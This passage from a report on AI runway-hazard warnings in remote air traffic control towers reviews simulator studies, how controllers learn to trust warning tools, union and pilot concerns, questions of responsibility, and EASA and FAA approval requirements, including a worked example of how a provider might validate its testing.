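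Stopping the sound when the controller faces the event spares her an unnecessary warning. But a controller can face the runway without noticing a hazard on it, as happened at Haneda. Silence also becomes harder to interpret, because it could mean that there is no hazard or that she is already looking towards one. A silent signal, such as a mark on the screen, could stay on until she acknowledges the event.

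The paper describes no false alarms or missed hazards, so the results don't show how controllers would respond to cues that were sometimes wrong.

### Predicting awareness and fatigue

Two Chinese studies tried to detect when a controller needs help, but neither gave participants AI support. Both used eye-tracking glasses and a heart monitor in a simulated remote tower at the Civil Aviation Flight University of China, and most of the participants were trainees.

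Pan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Situational Awareness Prediction for Remote Tower Controllers*, studied six experienced instructors and 30 trainees with about 500 hours of practice each. The imaginary airport was a mixture of Wuhan and Changsha, both much larger than a typical remote tower site, and the weather was always clear. During ten scenarios, an experimenter asked each participant 20 questions about the traffic. Each answer gave a score:

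awareness score = 0.7 × accuracy + 0.3 × (1 − normalised response time)

A correct answer given in half the maximum normalised time scores 0.85, while an instant wrong answer scores 0.3. The researchers then trained a model to predict this score from features of the eye and heart recordings. The model accounted for 78% of the variation in scores, after adjustment for the number of features.

One of the most influential features was how evenly participants spread their gaze over five regions of the display, measured as

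gaze entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of gaze in each region. Gaze spread equally over all five gives 2.32 bits. If 80% falls on one region and 5% on each of the others, the result is 1.12 bits. More even gaze raised the predicted score, while frequent returns to the same region lowered it. Pan and colleagues suggest that people who keep returning may be searching without a plan. In a multiple remote tower, returning often to each airfield is part of the job, so a model trained on one airport could mistake good practice for poor awareness.

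The model also predicted one score for a stretch of 12 to 15 minutes. That might help a supervisor plan breaks, but it is far too slow for deciding how to present a runway warning. The score also measures how well people answer questions, and a question draws attention to its subject, while a controller who has overlooked a truck at her second airfield gets no such prompt.

Each participant contributed 20 of the 720 data sets. Pan and colleagues tested the model by ten-fold cross-validation, which holds out a different tenth of the data for testing each time, but they do not say whether they kept each person's data together. If the same people appeared in both training and testing, the model may have partly learned their individual habits.

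In *Dual-Stream Fusion of Eye-Tracking and ECG Signals for Fatigue Detection*, Song, Pan and colleagues (2026) had six instructors and 28 trainees rate their fatigue on a 7-point scale after each scenario. The researchers treated ratings of 1 to 3 as alert and 5 to 7 as fatigued, then divided the recordings into five-second windows that began two seconds apart. A model classified each window as alert or fatigued.

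When Song and colleagues divided the windows randomly between training and testing, the model was right 85% of the time and found 83% of the fatigued windows. But neighbouring windows share three of their five seconds, so the model was partly being tested on recordings used in training. They therefore also tested it on one person at a time, after training it on everyone else. Accuracy fell to 71%, and the model found only 23% of the fatigued windows. About two thirds of all windows were alert, so a program that labelled every window "alert" would have been right about 66% of the time.

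The results also varied widely between people. Song and colleagues improved them by adding some data from the person being tested, but they caution that overlapping windows may have inflated the improvement. The 85% figure alone could persuade a provider to buy such a system. For a new controller, a fatigue monitor that misses 77 of every 100 fatigued windows would create its own reliance problem, because a supervisor might take the lack of a warning as proof that the controller is alert.

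### The simulations compared

| Study | Participants | Setting | Did the AI make errors? | Did researchers measure behaviour? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTY, 2025 (ENAC) | 17 controllers | Toulouse by radio, Muret with AI warnings | Not stated | Yes, but not to assess performance | None in the public summaries |
| Digital tower assistant, 2022 (Lundin Palmerius and colleagues) | 5 controllers | Two airfields; a person played the assistant | None described | Yes, but no analysis of eye movements | All five delegated the landing; some needed repeated reminders |
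| DLR speech recognition (Ohneiser and colleagues) | 9 controllers in the final runs | Three airfields per controller | Yes, 10.7% of words | Spoken commands | Software recognised 80.7% of commands |
| Sound and vibration, 2019 (Aricò and colleagues) | 16 controllers | Muret only; cues without AI | None described | Yes, response times | Faster responses, but timers stopped at different points |
| Awareness prediction, 2025 (Pan and colleagues) | 6 instructors, 30 trainees | One large airport; no AI support | Prediction errors only | Answers to questions, eye movements | Model accounted for 78% of variation in scores |
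| Fatigue detection, 2026 (Song and colleagues) | 6 instructors, 28 trainees | Simulated remote tower; no AI support | Yes, in classifying fatigue | Eye movements; fatigue was self-rated | Model found 23% of fatigued windows in new people |

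## Acceptance in working towers

Controllers have handled real traffic from camera images since 2015, but they have far less experience with AI warnings. Working remote towers reportedly use labels, tracking and motion detection, while software that itself decides something is a hazard is still in trials. Evidence that controllers accept the cameras is therefore little help in predicting whether they would accept the warnings.

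### Sweden, Norway and London City

The first aircraft to use a remote tower in regular service landed at Örnsköldsvik in northern Sweden. Controllers guided it from Sundsvall, about 150 km away (*Sweden opens world's first remote air control tower*, 2015). By 2020, the Sundsvall centre also served Linköping and Sundsvall's own airport (Shetland News, 2020).

Norway's first remote tower opened at Røst, in the Lofoten islands, in October 2019. By July 2022, the centre in Bodø served four airports. Describing the lessons so far, Avinor's chief executive put trust in the technology first and said that both employees and local communities needed it (Foss (2022), in *Avinor's digital remote towers system*). In April 2025, the system covered 14 airports and seven more were due to join within two or three years, according to *Remote towers* by Kongsberg, which supplies the system. London City's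 remote tower had recently opened as of July 2021 (Business Aviation Insider, *Flight Crews*, 2021).

These years of service show that controllers can do the job from cameras. They are weaker evidence that controllers like it, because a controller whose airport has moved to screens can't choose to go back to the window. Most public accounts of the work also come from managers and suppliers. Henrik Sjöberg, interviewed by the Italian air navigation provider ENAV about running several remote towers from one centre, said the working environment was better than in a single tower because controllers never work alone. He also said controllers can qualify for another airport sooner, since the equipment is the same for every airport.

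Both are plausible reasons for controllers to accept a remote tower centre, but they have little to do with trust in the pictures. A controller might value having colleagues nearby and still think she sees less than she did from the window, as the controllers at Erfurt did in 2012.

Outage records for these sites are hard to find, so it is difficult to say whether controllers' trust matches the system's reliability. A controller who has never seen the picture freeze may trust it because it is reliable or because she has not worked there long. Telling these apart would require providers to publish how often the picture failed, for how long, and what the controllers did.

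### Bartow and Kenai

The FAA announced on 6 November 2026 that digital towers were operating at Bartow in Florida and Kenai in Alaska. Bartow's tower had begun operating in September, according to Ryan.

Bartow's equipment is better documented. Airport Improvement's *Bartow Executive Redefines Air Traffic Control With Digital Tower* (2025) describes a system that can highlight the active runway and draw boxes around aircraft. Each box is labelled with the registration, speed, range and altitude that the aircraft transmits. Thermal cameras pick up aircraft in fog or rain, and motion detection finds movements in the sky too small for the eye to see. These functions help the controller find and identify traffic, but the article doesn't describe any that assess whether something is dangerous.

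Fifteen screens on a 130-degree arc show the full 360 degrees around the airfield. John Helms, who runs the airport authority, calls this a huge benefit because controllers only have to turn their heads to look "behind" them. But everything looks about 64% narrower than it would from a window, a stronger compression than at sites that use arcs of 180 or 220 degrees.

Bartow's new digital tower is also easier for controllers to reach than the old one, because its control room is at ground level. The old tower, opened in 1943, has six storeys, outdoor stairs and no lift. If a questionnaire at Bartow found high acceptance, some of it could be due to the easier access rather than the cameras.

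Kenai's arrangement would allow a better test. The existing tower would stay fully operational as a backup and run alongside the digital one, according to FAA slides shown to the airport commission and reported in Alaska News' *Kenai airport is one of the first two in the US* (2026). The FAA chose the site partly because it has paved, gravel and seaplane surfaces. If staff recorded every case in which the window and the cameras led to different judgements, Kenai could repeat the Erfurt comparison with current equipment, real traffic and many more hours. But as long as the old tower is staffed, controllers' willingness to use the new one is weak evidence of how they would feel without a backup.

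The reports on the opening quote the FAA's administrator, airport owners and a local aviation group, but no controllers. AIN reports that the Venice Aviation Society, whose Florida airport is due to get a digital tower, expects it to improve safety and make the airport a quieter neighbour. Before the opening, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association said remote towers could help increase safety and were "a viable option for some airports" (Lynch, 2025, *FAA Runs Tests while Winter Haven Preps for Remote Tower*). These opinions come from people who will use or pay for the service but won't have to clear aircraft to land from a screen.

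An earlier American remote tower, at Leesburg, Virginia, provided air traffic control from 2018, and the FAA judged it operationally viable in 2021. The agency ended the programme in June 2023 after the supplier, Saab, withdrew from the design approval process. The closure was unrelated to users' opinions of the tower. Ryan reports that aviation organisations and elected officials opposed the decision. The controllers moved into a temporary mobile tower.

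### Conversion training in Lower Saxony

The most detailed figures on staff moving to a remote tower come from Germany. Before the Lower Saxony centre in Braunschweig opened, eight controllers from Braunschweig airport and five flight information officers from Emden, a smaller airfield without air traffic control, trained in a DLR simulator that copied their future desks. *From Tower to Center* (Metz, Hagl and Jakobi, 2026) reports their progress through four 45-minute runs and a one-hour exam.

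The desk had a 180-degree panorama that the controller could rotate, two steerable zoom cameras, an infrared camera and a radar display. The zoom cameras could follow a selected aircraft or vehicle, and the system highlighted tracked aircraft in the panorama. Metz and colleagues do not describe any hazard warnings.

After each run, participants rated their situation awareness and their trust in the system from 0 ("never") to 6 ("always"). These are the averages:

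| Run | Controllers' awareness | Controllers' trust | Officers' awareness | Officers' trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.42 | 3.04 | 4.27 | 4.83 |
| 2 | 4.77 | 3.56 | 5.43 | 5.37 |
| 3 | 4.56 | 3.69 | 5.20 | 4.80 |
| 4 | 4.88 | 3.48 | 4.90 | 4.23 |
| Exam | 5.04 | 3.46 | 5.50 | 5.30 |

All four averages were higher in the exam than in the first run, but none of the increases was statistically significant. For awareness, *p* was 0.06 among the controllers and 0.14 among the officers. The paper gives the same test results for trust, which is probably a copying error. The controllers' average trust rose by only 0.42 points, and the standard deviation across controllers was more than 1 point, so the correct *p* for their trust is probably much higher than 0.06.

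The statistical test was a poor choice because it treats the first run and the exam as if different people had taken them. This discards the most useful information, which is how much each person changed. A paired test might have found a significant increase in awareness. The later runs were also mostly harder, so learning raised the scores while difficulty lowered them.

Metz and colleagues read the awareness and trust scores as a sign that staff had accepted their new working conditions. This seems generous for the controllers, whose trust ended just above the middle of the scale and slightly below its level in the third run. Participants were also training for desks they were about to work at, which may have discouraged low ratings. A high awareness rating also doesn't show that a controller saw everything on the runway, because she can't report a hazard she never noticed.

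The larger difference was between the two groups, with the officers trusting the system more than the controllers in every run, significantly so in the first two and the exam. All five officers had come straight from training, while the controllers had held licences for ten years on average. Having never worked in a conventional tower, the officers had no window view to compare with the screens. This could have made them more open to the technology or less aware of what it leaves out, but the study can't separate these explanations from the differences between the two airfields. At ENAC, students were also more willing than experts to use an AI tool for en-route conflicts.

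Taxi time, the only measure of how efficiently they handled traffic, fell by 5 seconds for the controllers and 25 seconds for the officers between the first run and the exam. Again, neither drop was statistically significant. Taxi times also depend heavily on where aircraft park, and they don't show whether anyone would have spotted a stray vehicle.

### How controllers learn a tool's limits

The closest thing to operating experience with AI warnings is controllers' long use of conventional warning tools. Rob Procter and Mark Rouncefield have been studying this use in Britain through ethnography, watching people at work and talking to them about it. Their research is part of Project Bluebird, in which NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute are developing AI agents for air traffic control. It took place in training simulators and two operations rooms, where controllers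 manage aircraft in sectors of airspace, and did not cover remote towers.

One controller in Procter and Rouncefield (2025, in *Trustworthy AI*) recalls a tool that predicted conflicts between aircraft. At least half of the conflicts it showed were never real, and the controller had to get good at weeding those out. That share is close to the one Wickens and colleagues found at American en-route centres, where 47% of warnings were false. Another controller thought a tool was right about 90% of the time and was cautious in the situations where it wasn't: "I've been caught out here before."

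Procter and Rouncefield call these patterns "trust contours". A controller learns where a tool is dependable and where it isn't, and varies her trust in it accordingly. In Lee and See's terms, her trust has high resolution.

*Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) describes what this knowledge consists of. Controllers remember cases in which a tool misled them and hear about others from colleagues. They also know roughly how the tool works. For example, the conflict detector uses the clearances controllers have issued, so they can often work out why it predicts a conflict that won't happen. When in doubt, they compare one tool with another. They are also trained never to rely solely on a tool when making a decision.

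Controllers learn much of this from each other. British controllers work in "watches", groups that share the same shifts for long periods and swap tips about equipment. Different watches use the same tools in different ways. Controllers are similarly careful with colleagues. They use shortcuts and leave more unsaid with someone they know well, but are more formal and state their intentions with someone who has only just qualified. Before they have worked with a new colleague, they trust the training and testing that qualified that person.

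The 2025 paper concludes that AI tools can be useful without being perfectly dependable, as long as controllers can recognise when to doubt them. This is reasonable and fits the American finding that controllers kept traffic apart despite many false alarms. But the evidence is mostly self-reports from 12 controllers and some instructors, and the researchers did not count how often controllers dismissed true warnings. The controllers at Haneda also believed they knew their system's weaknesses, and that belief may have contributed to their missing the critical warning.

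### Why a new AI warning is harder to learn

A controller at a quiet remote tower would have far fewer chances to learn. At 30 movements a day, the illustrative system with the middle threshold gives about 120 warnings a year, 10 of them true. If five controllers share the work equally, each sees 24 warnings a year, of which about two are true. The system also misses a hazard roughly once every two years, and the team learns of the miss only if somebody notices the hazard.

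At that rate, a controller could learn within a year that the software is often wrong about gulls, but not that it misses vehicles at dusk. She would learn from experience when to doubt a warning much sooner than when to doubt the absence of one, and the second matters more at a multiple remote tower.

Colleagues could fill some of the gap. A centre like Bodø brings together people who would otherwise work alone in separate towers, so if Sjöberg is right about teamwork, knowledge of the software's faults should spread faster there. That knowledge may not transfer well between airfields, though. Learning that a hangar's evening shadow sets off false alarms at one airfield doesn't help a controller at another with different cameras and no hangar. Shared stories can also make controllers distrust the warnings too much, since people are more likely to pass on an absurd false alarm than a routine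 correct warning.

Knowing how a tool works also helps controllers less when the tool is a neural network. A controller who knows which clearances a conflict detector has can predict how it will behave, but nobody can work out in the same way why a neural network mistook one wet patch of concrete for an animal and ignored another. After engineers retrain the network, some of what controllers learned about the old version may no longer be true, even though the screen looks the same.

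A provider would therefore have to deliberately teach much of what British controllers pick up over years. Before a controller first uses the system, the provider could show her recorded false alarms and staged misses from her own airfield, then repeat the exercise after each software change. It could also compare how different shifts respond to warnings. If one shift checks every vehicle warning while another dismisses most of them, at least one has misjudged the system.

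Procter and Rouncefield argue that designers should support this adjustment of trust in real time rather than leave it all to the controller. They also warn that controllers could lose skills if AI agents controlled traffic and people only supervised. British controllers must already control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to keep their qualification for a position. With hazard warnings, the skill most at risk is scanning the runway without help. Regular simulator sessions with the warnings switched off would maintain that skill and show whether it had declined.

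### What controllers' bodies, pilots and providers want

Controllers' organisations don't oppose remote towers as such. In *Digitisation of Aerodrome Air Traffic Services* (2018), the providers' association (CANSO), the controllers' federation (IFATCA) and the federation of air traffic technicians (IFATSEA) jointly asked ICAO for common guidelines. IFATCA's *Review of Policy ADME 2.6* (2025) went further and recommended dropping the federation's own rule that cameras must not replace the view from a conventional tower. According to the paper, the ban was out of date because international rules already allow approved camera systems.

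The main dispute is over one controller serving several airfields at once. IFATCA's *Remote Tower Provisional Policy* (2025) does not support this, for reasons that include situation awareness, radio confusion and equipment failure. At the federation's 2024 conference, most if not all member associations opposed simultaneous service, but they worried that a flat refusal would exclude them from decisions about it, which is partly why the policy uses softer wording.

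Radio is one example of how practical the objections are. If each airfield keeps its own frequency, the controller may miss a call or transmit on the wrong frequency. After a runway warning, transmitting on the wrong one could send an urgent go-around instruction to the wrong airfield. If the frequencies are joined, pilots hear instructions meant for another airport.

IFATCA's strongest point is that controllers have mostly tested the arrangement in simulators, where nobody carries real responsibility. Avinor's 2026 trial with real traffic only partly addresses this, because the trial's staff don't issue clearances.

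IFATCA also makes a weaker argument, about attention. It cites laboratory research in which people could attentively track only about four moving objects, and suggests that several airfields would exceed this limit. But controllers don't have to follow every aircraft continuously by eye, and it is ordinary work to be responsible for five aircraft at a single airport, as the Haneda tower controller was.

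National unions have also objected to the cameras. EASA's *Appendix to Decision 2019/004/R* (2019) records a comment from Germany's GdF that remote tower staff can't use two-eyed depth vision to judge distance and therefore can't keep aircraft adequately separated. They do lack this depth vision, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because two-eyed vision hardly helps at the distances controllers work with, even from a real tower window.

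IFATCA's criticism of extra tools applies most directly to AI warnings. The federation accepts that labels, frames and zoom functions can improve awareness, but says that too many of them, without clear procedures for their use, may overload controllers and reduce their awareness. It asks for automation to come with instructions, which Haneda's controllers lacked.

Staffing and cost explain much of this. IFATCA quotes a 2019 study by the consultancy Copenhagen Economics, which found that remote towers achieve their full savings only if controllers serve several airports at once. Avinor also expects this to cut costs, and says lower costs help preserve Norway's network of routes. In Florida, Bartow's control room is due to take on Winter Haven as well, but the programme manager at Frequentis, which supplied Bartow's system, says each airport will need its own dedicated controllers.

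After the 43-day government shutdown of 2025, the American controllers' union, NATCA, told the Senate that the country had 3,800 fewer fully certified controllers than the FAA's target. A provider with such a shortage has good reason to want software that lets fewer people cover more airfields. But the shortage doesn't make the software better at finding hazards, and if managers introduce warnings and staff cuts together, controllers may reject the warnings because of the cuts.

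*Safe Skies*, from the International Transport Workers' Federation, says that engagement and consultation with staff are seriously lacking in many cases. According to Aviation Week's *Transport Workers Express Concerns Over Remote Towers*, the federation regards staff acceptance as essential to success and wants enforceable rules against unsafe operations under cost pressure. Unions have an interest in protecting jobs and suppliers in selling systems, so neither side's statements are neutral evidence about safety.

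Pilots worry more about a whole centre failing. *Remote Towers* (2025), by the international and European pilots' associations, IFALPA and ECA, also rejects simultaneous service. IFALPA and ECA note that one failure could close both an aircraft's destination and the alternate airport it would divert to. This is plausible in Norway, where 14 airports are served from Bodø. The associations want alternates that don't depend on the same centre as the destination, and they want safety assessments made public.

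### Who is responsible when a warning goes wrong

IFALPA and ECA say that responsibility for safe flight in a remote tower environment "is thereby not clarified", referring to failures of a whole centre. A doubtful warning raises the question of the individual controller's responsibility. IFATCA's review of its camera policy notes an older concern that replacing the window with cameras might weaken "the protection afforded" to controllers. The review doesn't define this protection, but it probably means protection from being blamed for what a less direct view fails to show.

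The same policy says that aerodrome controllers should not be liable for accidents that happen while another unit is responsible for the aircraft, as on a separately managed apron. This principle gives controllers little protection when they use AI warnings. The software controls no aircraft and holds no licence, so the controller remains in charge whether it is right or wrong.

A controller risks more blame for ignoring a true warning than for obeying a false one. If she ignores a true warning and two aircraft collide, the log will show that she received it. If she obeys a false one, the usual result is an unnecessary go-around and perhaps a complaint from the airline. A controller who fears blame will therefore tend to comply even when she thinks a warning is probably false. Complying may be the safer choice when the warning is about a vehicle on the runway, but managers who saw her obey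 every warning could mistake self-protection for trust. Her compliance would also hide the false alarm problem from the people who could fix it.

Missed hazards put the controller in a worse position. British controllers learn never to rely solely on a tool, and a similar rule at a remote tower would make her responsible for finding whatever the software misses. This is demanding but fair when she handles one airfield. When she handles two, she can't watch both runways at once, so the provider would be relying on the software while training her not to. If a truck then went unnoticed at the second airfield, an investigator could fault her for relying on the software, even though her roster had left her no choice.

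A provider could settle some of this before introducing warnings. Its procedures could state which warnings require immediate action and confirm that controllers who follow them won't be disciplined if the warning proves false. They could also set how often a controller must scan each airfield and treat a hazard missed between scans as a failure of the system's design. The provider also needs to limit how recordings are used. The French controllers surveyed by Servais and colleagues rejected physiological monitoring if managers could see the data. They might well object to a log of every warning they overruled, though without one nobody can find out whether they were right to overrule them.

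## What regulators require before AI warnings are used

A remote tower with AI warnings needs approval for both its camera system and its AI. The camera system has to show the airfield well enough for a controller to work from it. Any AI function that interprets the picture needs separate evidence that it works, because software can miss a truck that is plainly visible on the screen. Regulators in Europe and the United States have detailed requirements for the cameras, but their requirements for the AI are much less settled.

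### The camera system in Europe

Under EASA's guidance on remote towers, which sets no single pass mark, the air traffic provider works out what its controllers need to see at a particular airfield, checks that the system shows it, and carries out a safety assessment using procedures the aviation authority accepts. EASA recommends judging the picture as a whole, at dawn, in daylight, at dusk and in darkness. One suggested test follows an aircraft from five nautical miles out until it has landed and taxied to the apron. Controllers must also be able to tell when the image is corrupt, delayed or frozen.

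In trials, some systems made dusk look brighter on screen than it was outside. EASA is concerned that controllers might choose the wrong airfield lighting or fail to realise that it has become too dark for warning software to work well.

For technical measurements, EASA refers to ED-240, a standard from EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation electronics. The current revision, ED-240B, is EUROCAE's *Minimum Aviation System Performance Standard for Remote Tower Optical Systems* (2023). EASA's guidance cites the previous revision because it came out four months before ED-240B. The standard covers performance from the camera lens to the screen. The provider specifies which objects controllers must be able to detect or recognise, and in which areas, an approach introduced in EUROCAE's *MASPS for Remote Tower Optical Systems* (2021). Nobody has to show that objects the provider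 leaves off its list, such as geese, are visible.

Both documents cover some automated detection. ED-240B includes optional requirements for visual tracking and for zoom cameras that follow a moving object, but its published scope doesn't mention software that judges whether an object is a hazard. EASA's guidance also covers video processing that highlights small debris, as an optional aid that the provider should evaluate in depth, including its effects on controllers. EASA warns that controllers may come to depend on such aids and wants procedures for when the aids fail, but its section on them gives no acceptable rate of missed objects or false alarms.

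EASA also strongly recommends letting controllers switch off anything drawn over the picture. This makes sense for labels that clutter the view, but the display would need to show clearly when warning boxes are off.

### The FAA's System Design Approval

In the United States, a manufacturer submits its design to the FAA, which evaluates it at a technical centre in Atlantic City, according to the FAA's *Digital Tower (DT) Systems*. The FAA's draft circular *Remote Tower Systems* (2022) describes mandatory design reviews, an evaluation of an installed system and a process for accepting later changes. Each airport's installation is then commissioned separately. Ryan reports that Frequentis received the first System Design Approval in September 2026, initially for single-runway airports in Class D airspace (the type around many smaller American airports with a tower).

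The most detailed public list of requirements is a draft, the FAA's *Remote Tower (RT) Systems Minimum Functional and Performance Requirements for Non-federal Applications* (2024). It isn't clear whether the FAA judged the Frequentis system against exactly this version. The main figures are:

| Requirement | Draft limit |
|---|---|
| Frame rate | At least 25 per second |
| Delay from camera to screen | At most 1 second |
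| Magnification | At least 7 times |
| Time to turn the zoom view by 60 degrees | At most 2 seconds |
| Chance of an undetected malfunction that gives hazardously misleading information | At most 3 in 100,000 in any 120 seconds |
| Time to tell the controller of such a malfunction | At most 1 second |

The required minimum frame rate is barely above the highest rate tested in DLR's landing experiment. Even at that highest rate, controllers misjudged more than a fifth of the stopping aircraft. With the maximum permitted delay, an aircraft touching down at 70 m/s would be 70 m further along the runway than it appeared on screen.

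The manufacturer states how far away controllers can detect, recognise and identify a person, a vehicle and a small aircraft in bright daylight under a cloudless sky. These distances limit where the cameras can go. The objects do not include animals, birds or debris. A system could therefore meet these requirements without anyone measuring how far away a deer is visible at dusk.

The draft does require a visible and audible "ATC Alarm", but this signals a failure of the tower system, not something on the runway. Boxes around objects are optional. If a manufacturer adds them, they must meet the same limits on frame rate and delay and must not interfere with controllers' work. The manufacturer decides through its own safety process how rigorously to develop such extras.

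The limit on misleading information is a poor safeguard against missed hazards. It allows about one undetected malfunction every 1,100 hours, but a neural network that fails to detect a van at dusk has arguably not malfunctioned, because it is running as its engineers built it. A tower could therefore meet the limit even if its detector missed 30% of vehicles at dusk.

In *FAA Approval for Digital Tower Operations Opens New Era for US Airports* (2026), Frequentis describes its FAA approval as a validated pathway for modernising American airspace. It is unclear from public accounts whether the approval covers the boxes around aircraft that Airport Improvement describes at Bartow. There is no public sign that the FAA has approved an AI hazard warning for a digital tower.

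### EASA's levels of AI

EASA classifies AI by how much it leaves to people. At level 1, the system assists a person. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning splits this level into help with taking in information (1A) and help with choosing what to do (1B). At level 2, people and AI work as a team, and the system can carry out some decisions itself. At level 3, called advanced automation, the system acts with little or no human supervision.

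The level of a runway warning depends on what the system does after it detects a truck:

| What the system does | Likely level |
|---|---|
| Sounds a warning and draws a box around the truck | 1A |
| Also advises the controller to send the arrival around | 1B |
| Sends the arrival into a holding pattern, but lets the controller take over | 2 |
| Tells the pilot to go around, with no controller supervising | 3 |

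The Swedish digital tower assistant behaves like a level 2 system, while TRUSTY's red boxes fit level 1A. The level depends on how much authority the system has, not how much it influences controllers, so a warning that controllers always follow without checking is still level 1.

### The proposal and the AI Act

EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The consultation ran for three months and covered assistance and teaming, as Bailey reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*. A runway warning at level 1 (assistance) or level 2 (teaming) would therefore be in scope.

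These specifications are generic, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to build them into the rules for each part of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. The regulations EASA lists for this work include those on air traffic services, ground equipment and checking that equipment meets the rules. EASA does not appear to have adopted the specifications by early December 2026, so a provider can use them to prepare but probably can't yet get a warning system approved under them.

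The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI do not apply directly to air traffic systems, including those that produce tower warnings. The requirements, set out in Chapter III, Section 2, cover matters such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Article 108 instead changes the EU's main aviation law so that the European Commission must take these requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI used as a safety component. EASA describes its proposal as a response to them. The Act's separate list of high-risk uses in critical infrastructure includes road traffic but not air traffic.

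A 2026 amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Neither date is a deadline for tower warnings, because aviation rules must first put the requirements into effect. European air traffic providers must already assess the safety of any change to their systems, whether or not it involves AI.

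### Applying the requirements to one warning

Suppose an airfield with one runway and 30 movements a day wants a warning that sounds when a vehicle is on the runway and an arrival is within two miles. For such a warning, EASA's approach to AI combines an analysis of the system's purpose and what could go wrong, evidence about how engineers built and tested it, human factors work, and measures against the remaining risk.

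**Operating conditions.** The applicant has to define the conditions in which the AI is meant to work. For this warning, the conditions might be that the vehicle is at least 2 m across and up to 1,700 m from the camera, in daylight or at dusk, with visibility above 5 km. The system should also monitor whether it is still within these limits. If fog cuts visibility to 5 km or less, it should alert the controller that warnings are unavailable.

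**Data.** The training and test data must represent those conditions, and engineers must keep the two sets separate. EASA slides from November 2025 also include the AI Act's requirement to examine data for biases that could affect people's health and safety. A vehicle detector could have such a bias if its training pictures showed hundreds of yellow airport trucks and hardly any dark private cars. It might then be worst at detecting those cars, which are the vehicles least likely to have permission to be on the runway.

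To measure missed hazards, the provider could repeatedly drive vehicles onto the closed runway. If the system catches the vehicle in every one of *n* independent runs, the provider can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below *m* when

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *m*).

For a miss rate below 5%, this gives 59 runs without a miss, or 93 runs in total if the system misses one vehicle. A limit of 1% would take 299 runs without a miss. The provider needs this many runs in each condition, because a system that works well at noon may not work well at dusk.

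This is less work than it may seem. If each run takes two minutes and the right light lasts half an hour, the team can do 15 runs in an evening and finish 59 in four evenings. But it should use more evenings and different vehicles, because runs under the same sky with the same truck are not really independent.

False alarms require a different test. The system could monitor normal traffic for several months without showing its warnings to controllers, while staff check each one. To show that there is less than one false alarm per 1,000 movements, the test would need about 3,000 movements without a false alarm. At this airfield, that takes 100 days, which is too short to include every season.

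EASA wants explanations that are clear, relevant to the task and available when the user needs them. To show that telling controllers which rule triggered a warning helps, the provider could compare their responses to true and false warnings with and without that information.

In its slides, EASA moves overreliance from the ethics objectives to human factors. This seems right, because a provider can test for overreliance in a simulator by making the system miss a vehicle after controllers have got used to the system.

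**Monitoring in service.** The provider would have to keep checking performance after launch and repeat the relevant tests whenever engineers retrain the model. The FAA draft helps by requiring towers to record the main picture and any optional overlays, and to keep the latest 45 days of recordings. At this airfield, 45 days covers only 1,350 movements. If one movement in 1,000 involved a hazard, the recordings would contain one or two hazards, so staff would need to save the relevant clips before the system overwrites them.

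Published research supplies only a small part of this evidence:

| Evidence | What research supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate in each condition | TRUSTY's results for trucks and aeroplanes in one video | Results at dusk, at night, in glare and in fog |
| Independent test cases | Many marked frames, possibly of the same few vehicles | Different vehicles, days and airfields |
| False alarm rate | No figure for TRUSTY's video warnings | Months of normal traffic |
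| Useful explanations | Preferences, and responses to safe advice | Responses to deliberately wrong warnings |
| Effect on controllers | TRUSTY's simulation with 17 controllers, without public results | Scanning habits and responses to missed hazards |
| Monitoring in service | NATS's description of its approach at Heathrow | Error logs from a working tower |

TRUSTY was an early research project that did not seek approval, so these gaps are not a failing. But a provider couldn't fill them by citing the literature. Even complete results from another airfield would not be enough, because the cameras, background and traffic would differ.

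### Do the rules ask too much or too little?

A supplier could reasonably object that these requirements are excessive for a tool that only gives advice, since the controller still makes the decision. An airfield that can't afford the tests will have no warnings, which may be worse than having imperfect ones. Small airfields have the least money for testing, and they often have no radar to provide warnings instead.

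The proposed requirements are also broad. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes them as technology-independent and meant for all sectors of aviation. The objectives in EASA's slides include environmental impact, which has little to do with whether a controller notices a truck. EASA partly addresses this by applying some objectives from level 1 and others only from level 2.

The opposite objection is that level 1 is too lenient for runway warnings, because advice also changes what controllers look at. The invented system misses 30% of vehicles at dusk, and a controller working without it might find 90% of vehicles. If she keeps scanning as before, together they miss 3 vehicles in 100. If she relies on the system and finds only 60% herself, they miss 12 in 100, more than the 10 she would miss without warnings. The system makes the runway less safe once her own detection rate falls below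 about 67%. It would still be a level 1 system, because it has no authority over any aircraft.

This second objection is stronger where it concerns missed hazards and controllers' scanning. A safety assessment can't treat controllers as an independent check on the software unless someone has tested whether they still look for hazards themselves. Other requirements could be lighter for a simple warning. For example, a short rule that controllers can read takes less work to explain than a system that recommends actions.

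A provider could also reduce the cost by seeking approval only for warnings about vehicles in daylight, which would require far fewer test runs. The system could switch itself off when the light faded. That would be a reasonable first step as long as the display made it obvious that the system was off. But controllers would then have no warnings in the dark, when they are least able to see an unlit vehicle.
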